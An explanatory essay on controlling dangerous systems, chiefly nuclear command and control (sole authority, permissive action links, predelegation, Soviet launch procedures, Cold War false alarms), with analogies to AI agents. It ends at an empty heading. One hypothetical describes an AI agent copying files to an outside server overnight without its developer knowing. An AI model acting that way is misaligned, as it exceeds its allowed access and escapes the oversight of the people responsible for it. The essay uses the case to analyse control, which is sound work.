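# Human control of nuclear weapons, automated weapons and deployed AI systems when accidents, routine operations and subordinates intervene

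## What it means to control a dangerous system

A dangerous system is under control when the people formally in charge of it decide what it does and does not do. Governments have faced the problem of control since 1945, chiefly with nuclear weapons, where one wrong launch could kill millions and leaders may have only minutes to decide. Armed forces also face it with weapons that use computers to find and attack targets, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies face it with software that takes actions in the world. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear weapons. Officials and scholars use it in different ways, and some of their disagreements over words conceal disagreements over what can go wrong.

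### Authority, ability and knowledge

Authority is the recognised right to order an act, while ability is the physical means to carry it out. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, a survey of launch procedures in the nuclear-armed states, treat authority as a legal or political matter and ability as a physical and military one. They add that in most of these states, if not all, authority is held at a much higher level than ability. For example, a president or prime minister has the right to order a strike, but only officers with missiles and keys can carry it out.

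A leader can have the authority to use a weapon without the ability to use it, and the reverse is also possible. In August 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was at his holiday house at Foros in Crimea when senior officials tried to seize power. According to The Moscow Times, at 4:32 in the afternoon generals who seemed loyal to the plotters cut every connection to the house. This included the link used by the three duty officers who guarded his "nuclear briefcase", the portable equipment through which he would have ordered a launch. Nobody restored the link until the coup had failed. Gorbachev was still the lawful president, so he kept the authority to order a launch but lost the ability. Participants later disputed how isolated he really was, but his three days of detention raised fears abroad about who commanded the Soviet weapons. The National Security Archive (2021), a Washington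 research institute, has released a record of Gorbachev's talk with the American senator Sam Nunn on 2 September 1991, which did not reassure Nunn.

A British missile submarine is the reverse case, because its crew can fire but may not do so on its own authority. Only the prime minister may order a British nuclear strike (The Japan Times, 2025). Yet a submarine commander with the support of the crew can fire the Trident missiles without any code from the chain of command, according to the UK Defence Journal. The political scientist Vipin Narang (2019) likewise writes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that the boat carries all the information a launch requires. Asked in 1995 whether the Trident missiles would have permissive action links (coded locks that keep anyone without the right code from arming a weapon), the government replied that it did not comment in detail on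 such arrangements (Hansard, 1995). In 2007 it disclosed that British weapons had no such locks, the UK Defence Journal reports. Orders, training and the need for several people to cooperate restrain the crew.

AI adds a further difficulty, which takes a few terms to describe. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction at each step. Deployment means putting a model into use, and it is internal when the developer's own staff use the model and public when outsiders do. An evaluation environment is a test setting, normally closed off from outside systems, where people measure what a model can and will do.

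Suppose a developer gives an agent a long programming task on a Friday evening, and during the night the agent copies files to a server outside the company. The developer has the authority to stop it and a working stop button, but nobody reads the logs until Monday, so the developer does not know there is anything to stop. Control therefore requires timely knowledge as well as authority and ability. Nuclear commanders also need timely knowledge, though their typical problem is a false report, which may lead someone with full authority and ability to do something terrible.

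### Positive and negative control

Positive control is the set of measures that make a system act when someone properly orders it to, such as spare command posts and hardened radio links. Negative control is the set of measures that keep it from acting without such an order, such as coded locks and rules that require two people to act together. According to John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, one task of the American command system is to assure both kinds of control even under the enormous stress of a nuclear crisis.

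Governments want nuclear weapons always to fire on a legitimate order and never to fire without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the "always/never" dilemma. A lock that stops a rogue officer from firing also stops a loyal officer from retaliating if the government and its codes have just been destroyed. In Narang's terms, a force "fails safe" if it does nothing when orders from the centre cease, and "fails deadly" if its crews can then fire on their own. A state that fears the sudden loss of its leaders has a reason to want a force that fails deadly. Better engineering, such as communications that are harder to destroy, can ease the conflict, but Lewis and Tertrais see no obvious way to reconcile all the demands that governments place on these systems.

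Cold War documents use "positive control" in an older, narrower sense. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the United States' long-range bombers and land-based missiles, used the term for a procedure to get its bombers into the air before an attack could destroy them on the ground. Crews took off on an alarm, flew to a set point along the route and turned back there unless they received a coded "go" order. In the 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Air Force's chief of staff argued that radar would sometimes report attacks that were not real, and that bombers, unlike missiles, could launch on a doubtful warning and then return. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gave a similar account and added that a crew ordered to proceed still had to check the order with its base.

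In present-day terms, this procedure served both purposes. Getting the bombers airborne kept them usable, which is positive control, and the rule that crews turned back if they heard nothing was a negative control. The chief of staff claimed that the bombers could launch "without the slightest risk" on a false alarm. But Burr (2010), a historian at the National Security Archive, points out that crews were to some extent physically capable of using their weapons without authorization. He cites the memoir of Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who wrote that no electronic device kept a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. If Clawson remembered correctly, the rule depended on crews choosing to follow it. As Burr (2001) observes in *Launch on Warning*, missiles had no comparable procedure, since no one could recall them after launch.

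### Accidental, unauthorised and inadvertent use

Accidental use results from a malfunction or mishap, as when a bomb explodes in a crash. Unauthorised use occurs when people who are able to use a weapon do so without authority. Inadvertent use follows a proper order based on a false belief, or an escalation that went further than either side intended.

A launch on a false alarm counts as inadvertent use, although everyday speech would call it an accident. A sensor reports missiles that do not exist, officers pass the report up, and the president believes it and orders a counter-attack. The crews correctly verify that the order is genuine. Everything after the first report has worked as designed, including the locks, which have opened for the right people. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) likewise calls a launch accidental or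 unauthorised if it happens without direction from leaders, and an attack inadvertent if leaders direct it because they wrongly conclude that they are under attack. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett for the research organisation RAND, keeps this usage and gives a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as examples of what a nation might misread.

Wan (2019) sorts the cases differently in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. He divides possible nuclear use into four classes: doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental. He counts use driven by a false alarm as accidental, which he defines as use linked to error. He objects to the common division of all use into intentional and inadvertent because a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm blurs that line. His grouping is reasonable in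 that the original fault is often technical and better equipment may prevent it, but it combines dangers that need different remedies. A lock gives good protection against a thief or a mutinous officer, but none against a sincere order from a mistaken president. Better warning and more time would help prevent such an order, as would a policy of not acting on warnings at all.

### Launching before or after the blow

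A false alarm is more dangerous the sooner leaders are prepared to act. Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. It appeals to planners who fear that an enemy could destroy their missiles in the silos, but it relies entirely on the sensors and the people who read them to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

Launch under attack requires stronger evidence than launch on warning, but sources define the term differently. In Barrett and colleagues' usage, launch on warning requires a report from either satellites or radar, while launch under attack requires reports from both. Waiting for the second report leaves leaders less time to decide but lets fewer false alarms through. Burr, discussing a 1960 paper by planners at the US National Security Council, uses "launch under attack" for a launch that waits until instruments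 have confirmed nuclear explosions. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, whereas SAC reserved "launch under attack" for a reaction that waited for confirmation. Barrett and colleagues' usage is the most useful because it gives each term its own meaning and separates both from what happens after the bombs have fallen.

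Under a policy of "ride-out", leaders wait until enemy weapons have exploded and then strike back with whatever survives. A faulty sensor cannot by itself set off such a strike. Leaders could still be wrong about who caused an explosion, and Barrett and colleagues include in their model the possibility that Russia or the United States might mistake a terrorist bomb for an attack by the other. Ride-out also requires a force large or well-protected enough to survive an attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under President Kennedy, seems to have been willing to build one. According to a witness whom the National Security Archive cites, he told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

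The looseness of the terms, and an ambiguity that Washington intended for Moscow, make it hard for an outsider to judge how exposed the American system is to a false alarm. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* quotes a State Department fact sheet saying that the United States has no launch-on-warning doctrine, and uses it against critics who say that the country maintains a posture of launch under attack. Yet the National Security Archive's documents show that American war plans have contained a launch-under-attack option since the late 1970s. Both statements can be true, since a government may keep an option without committing itself to use it. President Reagan took roughly that position in a directive that told planners not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but also to leave Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do.

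### Degrees of control and the ways it fails

Control comes in degrees. In the 1958 tests of the bomber procedure, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. In a real war the remaining one in twenty would have turned for home, so the Air Force's positive control over its bombers was incomplete even under good conditions. US Strategic Command, the successor to SAC, still measures the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to commit the weapon. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the command does not combine this figure with its figures for the reliability of the weapons, so nobody knows the overall probability that an order would produce its intended result.

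The degree of control also changes over time. Narang argues that every nuclear state at some point gives the people holding its weapons the ability to fire them, some in peacetime and others only deep into a war. The same arsenal may therefore be under tight central control one month and loose control the next. An AI developer's degree of control may depend on the action. The developer may be able to stop an agent's next step easily but unable to get back a file it has already sent.

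Control may fail in three ways, which recur in the military record and among AI developers. One is the accidental trigger, an unplanned event that prompts people or machines to act. Barrett and colleagues mention a faulty computer chip, wild animals and a training tape loaded at the wrong time, all of which operators or equipment have mistaken for signs of attack. For a developer, the equivalent might be a misconfigured evaluation environment that leaves an agent connected to the open internet.

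Routine operations are activities that someone approved earlier and that continue without a fresh decision. From 1958 SAC tested and then built up a programme that kept nuclear-armed B-52 bombers constantly in the air. Burr recounts that it ended after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive debris. Such a programme can continue on a given day without anyone at the top thinking about it, and so can an AI agent that works through a queue of tasks overnight.

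The last way control can fail is through subordinates, who may misunderstand their orders or depart from them on their own initiative. An engineer who gives an AI agent wider access than company policy allows is a subordinate in the ordinary sense. The agent has no duty to obey anyone, but its place in the chain of command is similar because it carries out instructions with some latitude.

A single event can involve an accident, a routine operation and a subordinate's decision. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a key electronic system failed at the North American air defence command, and for four minutes it seemed to the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) that the United States might be under nuclear attack. Following standing procedure, SAC alerted its stations around the world, and aircraft with hydrogen bombs moved onto the runways. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, suspected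 that the warning system had failed, so he did not alert the President. A 1962 essay in the New Left Review, which quotes the New York Times report of the incident, argued that fallible human judgement was more likely than defective weapons to cause accidental war. Power's suspicion was correct, but his decision meant that the President, who by Power's own account was the only person who could order a missile launch, took no part in deciding whether the attack was real.

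## How nuclear command systems divide authority and ability

General Power stated the formal rule that only the president could order a missile launch. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that he also told Congress he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Both statements could be true, because President Eisenhower had authorised certain commanders to act in his place if they could not reach him.

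### The president's sole authority

In the United States only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. Officials call this sole authority. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2025) traces the rule to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff had approved an order for the air force to carry out the first attacks and drop further bombs as they became ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called President Truman's part "one of noninterference". When Groves reported that a third bomb was nearly ready, the chief of staff wrote on the memo that dropping it needed "express authority from the President".

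Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from eager officers. In July 1948 he said he would not have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one, and that September the National Security Council adopted the rule as policy. The bombs of the time had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off, and Truman insisted on civilian custody. During the Cold War, officials came to defend the president's sole authority for a different reason, arguing that one person can respond to a surprise attack faster than a group.

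The rule that only the American president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons rests on executive policy and on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Truman claimed in 1946 that the rule was set by law, but Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that no American statute assigns authority over the weapons' use, and that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 deals with their transfer from civilian to military custody.

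### From the order to the launch

The American procedure is designed mainly for a surprise missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rockets, and ground stations send the data to the air defence command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty officers judge how likely the attack is to be real and bring increasingly senior people into a conference call, ending with the president. The president would then have less than ten minutes to decide, according to estimates that Knight-Boyle cites.

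A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president picks an option and proves his identity to officers at the command center with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". The card, which people often call "the nuclear codes", shows that he has the authority to give the order, but it doesn't unlock anything.

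Those officers have more of the ability to launch. They turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes to show that the message is genuine and codes to unlock the missiles. They could send it within about a minute. Launch crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, they enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time. Land-based missiles could fire two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15.

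Under the two-person rule, no one may handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone. Each land-based missile crew has two officers, and a submarine launch reportedly requires four people. The rule is a negative control, but the land-based force combines it with a voting system for positive control. Five crews share responsibility for a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews launch them. The missiles would still launch if the six officers in the other three crews refused or were killed.

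Nobody below the president has a formal veto. The defense secretary mainly advises, and Wellerstein cites confirmation from William Perry, who once held the post, that a determined president could bypass the secretary. Officers must disobey an illegal order, but an underground crew knows nothing of the circumstances and has to presume that a genuine order is lawful. In practice, only the officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the right response to a president who unexpectedly demanded a strike would be to ask for more information rather than to refuse.

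### Permissive action links

The unlocking codes are needed because the weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links. A modern lock is part of the warhead's design and allows only a few attempts at the code. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. Many of these were short-range weapons close to the front, and allied forces were meant to deliver some of them, so an ally or a frightened local commander might have taken control of one. Narang notes that such weapons had few negative controls before the locks arrived.

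He also stresses that a lock only delays use, since someone with enough skill and time might bypass it. A lock also does not protect against an officer who already holds the codes.

Several forces did without such locks for a long time. American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles on their own until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting the missiles with a coded control device. A submerged boat may lose contact with its government just when it most needs orders, so a lock that depends on a message has a bigger drawback at sea. Arceneaux (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that the United States offered the technology to Britain and Pakistan and that both declined. Britain preferred to trust its officers, while Pakistan feared that the Americans would hide something in the locks that could disable its weapons. Pakistan later developed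 its own version, which its forces may be able to bypass in a crisis.

### What a second key costs

Requiring more keys makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes an ordered launch less likely to take place. Suppose that during a crisis each keyholder independently has a 1 per cent chance of acting without orders and a 95 per cent chance of being available when a real order comes. If a launch requires *n* keys, the chance of an unauthorised launch is 0.01 to the power *n*, and the chance that an ordered launch takes place is 0.95 to the power *n*. Adding a second key cuts the first chance from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and the second from 95 per cent to about 90 per cent.

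| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Launch without orders | Launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 95% |
| Two keys at one post | 0.01% | 90.3% |
| Three keys at one post | 0.0001% | 85.7% |
| Two posts with two keys each, either post can launch | 0.02% | 99.0% |
| Five posts with two keys each, any post can launch | 0.05% | over 99.9% |
| Five posts with two keys each, two posts must agree | 0.00001% | 99.96% |

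Adding launch posts that can each fire the missiles raises both figures, because more people can carry out an order and more can act without one. The gain in readiness is much larger than the loss in safety, so two posts with two keys each are both readier and safer than a single keyholder. The last row uses the voting rule of an American missile squadron, though real crews also need the codes in the message.

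These calculations assume independence, meaning that one keyholder's actions don't help predict another's. But officers at the same post share a room and a commander, and hear the same rumours. If the second officer would go along with a rogue colleague one time in ten, the probability of an unauthorised launch with two keys is 0.1 per cent, ten times the figure in the table. A convincing forged order might deceive all five crews at once, a common-mode failure. One attack on the communications network could also silence every post, undoing the benefit of having extra ones.

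### Authority lent in advance

Launch keys restrain a crew, but they do little to stop a senior officer who can send the crew a valid order. Predelegation, in which the president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, let some officers send such orders. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had. The United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send nuclear orders from the president to the forces.

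That April, Eisenhower allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Wider instructions followed, parts of which he wrote himself, for cases when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. By 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack on these terms. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

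The main argument for predelegation is that it stops an enemy from disarming the country by killing the president or cutting his communications. It also cost next to nothing, whereas communication links that could survive every kind of attack would have been ruinously expensive. Feaver and Geers add that predelegation has a legal advantage. If the president died, the constitutional line of succession would run through officials who might be dead or know little about the war plans. Instructions the president had given in advance would keep the commanders' actions lawful in the meantime.

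Predelegation defeats the locks, because a commander who must act after all contact is lost needs everything required for a valid order, including the codes. He can therefore make an unauthorised strike look authorised to everyone below him, and only his own integrity prevents him from doing so. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation was much stronger for air defence weapons, which would have been useful only for moments and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada.

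Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in January 1961 that a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in force. Until 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance prescribed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers all recommended changes, and he revised the orders so that commanders could respond to one country alone and would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces.

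Whether any predelegation survives is uncertain. Knight-Boyle writes that presidents eventually ended it. The last formal grant, which the head of North American air defence had held since the 1960s, appears to have ended in 1992. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know. Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for some four decades, so current ones could exist without any public evidence of them.

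### The Soviet chain

Soviet leaders at first kept nuclear warheads away from the crews who would fire them. From 1958 the 12th Main Directorate, a separate branch of the defence ministry, held the warheads in its own stores, while bombers and early missiles stood on duty without them. The directorate's staff would have had to take out and fit the warheads before an attack, so the crews had neither the authority nor the ability to fire them. The navy was an exception, because a ship's crew took custody of its nuclear weapons when they came aboard, as on the submarine B-59 in 1962. This account comes from *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), which is based on a fragmentary record of semi-official histories, memoirs, interviews and some Soviet documents.

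Missiles in silos became a second exception in the later 1960s because they had to carry their warheads to fire at short notice. The specialists installed the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. The first Soviet weapons had no coded locks, which came much later, so designers took great care over the command procedure. One designer told Podvig that their target was to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though this does not show how safe the finished system was.

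The resulting procedure separated the ability to launch from the order to do so. In peacetime the system physically could not carry out a launch order. The top leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order anyone to fire. In the American system, one message carries both the order and the unlocking codes.

Officers judged the alarm of September 1983 false. If an alarm had reached the General Staff as genuine, the duty officer would have arranged a conference call among the political and military leaders. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, though he has no reliable information about exactly who had to take part. He considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. If the leaders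 had agreed, they would have sent the preliminary command from portable terminals. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch. This procedure allowed the leaders to respond to an uncertain warning without committing to a war.

The preliminary command carried its own risk because it also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. The post could send the order through Perimeter, a system of rockets that would transmit the launch command directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

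According to Podvig, documents show that Perimeter never ran in an automatic mode, although popular accounts describe it as a "Dead Hand" that would retaliate without human involvement. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed such a mode, which they would have switched on during a period of threat after notifying the other side, but Podvig says the documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders. Someone in the chain would still have had to assess the situation, but how much freedom that person had is unknown.

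### When the ability to fire passes down

Feaver divided command systems into two types. In an assertive system, leaders keep both the authority and the ability to fire, and the weapons stay unusable if the leaders stop communicating. In a delegative system, the people who hold the weapons can fire them without the leaders. Narang used this division in his earlier work but later found it too static, so he sorts states by when they hand over the ability to fire. Arceneaux also sorts states by timing and adds a middle type, conditional control, for those that hand over the ability early in a crisis.

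| When crews gain the ability to fire | Narang's examples | Arceneaux's term |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | Cold War United States, Britain, probably France | Delegative |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea, perhaps India | Conditional |
| In the middle of a war | Israel in the 1970s, South Africa in the 1980s | None |
| Late in a war | China | Assertive |

Control of Pakistan's weapons could change sharply in a crisis. In peacetime Pakistan appears to keep them in secure storage with their components apart. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and move them towards the front, where their crews could fire them even if they lost contact with the government. Narang remarks that the country might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the state was in mortal danger.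 According to Narang, Chinese missile units rehearse fitting warheads and firing after a simulated nuclear attack, but would gain the ability to launch only when ordered to do so. South Africa kept its six bombs in pieces and planned to reveal or test one if it was losing a war, to draw in the United States.

These classifications date from 2019 and rest on open sources about closely guarded systems. Narang offers those of Pakistan and North Korea as hypotheses. Arceneaux classes Russia's control as conditional and writes that Russia keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime, but Podvig describes silo missiles that have carried their warheads since the 1960s. Podvig's account is more detailed, and Arceneaux's description probably fits Russia's shorter-range weapons better. A country can use different control systems for different weapons.

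Arceneaux argues that early delegation can lead to nuclear war even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines. He imagines Russia assembling its weapons because Ukrainian or NATO forces seem to be approaching one of those lines. More officers could then fire the weapons, at a moment of confusion and with less political supervision. Western intelligence might also interpret the preparations as a sign that a strike is imminent. An attack on the weapons to prevent that strike would give Russia a reason to use them before losing them.

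One argument against central control is that it invites a decapitating strike, an attack meant to disable an arsenal by destroying the leaders or their communications. An enemy has more reason to attempt such a strike if it believes this would prevent every missile launch. Narang thinks Kim Jong Un could rationally let his missile crews fire without his order, because he must expect to lose contact with them early in a war with the United States. Early delegation may also strengthen deterrence, since an invader could not be sure that anyone in the capital could stop the defenders from using nuclear weapons. Arceneaux accepts that assertive control leaves a state less certain that it can retaliate, but judges it the form of control least likely to turn a crisis into a nuclear war.

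Much of the disagreement depends on how well a government's communications would survive a nuclear attack. China can wait if its orders would still get through afterwards. North Korea probably cannot count on that, so by centralising it would accept a danger that China has reduced by other means. Neither side has evidence from a nuclear war, and both reason from doctrine and commanders' likely incentives.

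### Whether the president should need a second consent

The current American debate is about the president, who is not subject to a two-person rule. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this sole authority. Two bills introduced in 2025 would limit it for first strikes. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require Congress's approval, while Representative Scott Peters's would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that the order is valid and lawful.

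Knight-Boyle doubts that either would work well. Officials might have to argue during a crisis about whether a strike counted as first use, and a limit on the commander-in-chief during a war could violate the Constitution. She also objects to any general requirement that a second person consent. A defence secretary owes his post to the president, so he may be a weak check, and if the second person died or could not be reached, the country might be unable to respond to an attack.

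Her last objection has less force against a proposal that Wellerstein describes, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The president would need two other people to agree, ordinarily the vice-president and the Speaker of the House, who are first in the line of succession. The president could act alone if they could not be reached, so an enemy would gain little by killing them. Wellerstein also asks why officers have no formal right to stop a reckless order if the public is supposed to rely on them to do so.

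Other reformers would leave the president's authority alone and give him more time to decide. William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, replied in an interview with Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when technicians restart them. He also feared that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever country finished first would be tempted to strike. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove its dangers.

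Weaver is not very worried about a president who orders a strike on a quiet day, when officers would have time to ask questions, but he sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when many more orders could pass as lawful. The bills on first use would not cover every such case. For example, Wellerstein describes a small state firing a single missile at the United States, after which a president might claim the right to respond with far greater force and without any check.

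## False alarms and the decision to launch

Requiring a second person's consent would do little to stop a launch on a false alarm, because both people would probably rely on the same mistaken report. American and Soviet warning systems produced many false alarms during the Cold War, and a Russian radar produced another in 1995. Officers dismissed the best-known false alarms quickly, some within minutes. The records show where the faults arose and who caught them, although two of the most famous stories are probably exaggerated.

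### How the American system sorts its warnings

The United States watches for missiles with heat-sensing satellites and with ground radars, which detect the missile itself some minutes after launch. The two work on different physical principles, so something that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analyses the data and sends the results to SAC, the Pentagon and a reserve center in Maryland.

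After two false alarms in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the missile attack warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conference calls that officers had held over 18 months to judge possible attacks.

| Type of call | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
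| Missile display conference, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior commanders as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | The president as well | 0 | 0 |

Officers held nearly seven routine calls a day and about two a week over a possible threat. The routine calls followed either a real physical event, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket, or a change to the sensors. Operators accept many of these calls because a less sensitive satellite might miss a real missile. Computer and communications faults were much rarer. NORAD staff estimated two or three a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

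### The moon, a test and a chip

One of the earliest American false alarms came on 5 October 1960, when a radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles and NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, and computers had interpreted the echoes as an attack. Officers had a reason to doubt that an attack was under way because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents, gives the same cause and adds that officers quickly recognised the report as false. If they had believed it, Eisenhower's predelegation would have removed one barrier to a nuclear response, although SAC's bombers would still have turned back without a "go" order.

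On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers compared the warning with the raw satellite data, contacted the radar stations and found no sign of missiles. They ended the threat assessment conference after six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that fairly calm relations with Moscow helped by making officers sceptical from the start.

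According to the National Security Archive, staff were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. The Archive calls the newspaper story that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer a distortion, though many later accounts repeat it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, also found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live system by mistake. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, was less certain how this happened. After four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, he told the Air Force's chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger 1980). NORAD then set up a separate test facility for $16 million, a sensible remedy whichever explanation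 was right.

The next serious failure began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. A little later the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

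Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different data. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the standing procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

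The fault was in a device NORAD used to send messages to the other posts. To check that the lines were working, it constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip costing 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's officers had no display of what the device was sending, so they could not see what SAC was seeing.

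The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. It recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the cause, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had changed the software to recognise a repeat, but it did not do so immediately. GAO counts the 6 June alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference. The senators do not, and they are probably right, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

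NORAD afterwards changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and gave its officers a display of everything it sent out. SAC had previously told its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, but now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

In an often-repeated account, Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Colonel William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to the November 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019), an arms control advocate, dates it to the alarm of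 3 June 1980.

The alarm Gates described seems more likely to have been the one in June. The November alarm began at 8:50 a.m., according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whereas the June alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. A chip that wrote twos in place of zeros could also easily have produced the figure of 2,200. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits only November. He was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and one of them may have merged the two events.

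Official investigators disagreed about how serious the alarms were. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater had earlier insisted that the June alarms in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. Both views are defensible because they concern different dangers. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger". But nobody convened the call that would have brought in the president during any of the alarms.

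The senators trusted the officers who had checked the data, but they found "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the error. They wondered whether the same people would have noticed a real attack that followed the stray data. In criticisms summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that circumstances also helped the officers. If the Soviet Union had tested missiles during one of the alarms, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or gone further.

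### Soviet and Russian alarms

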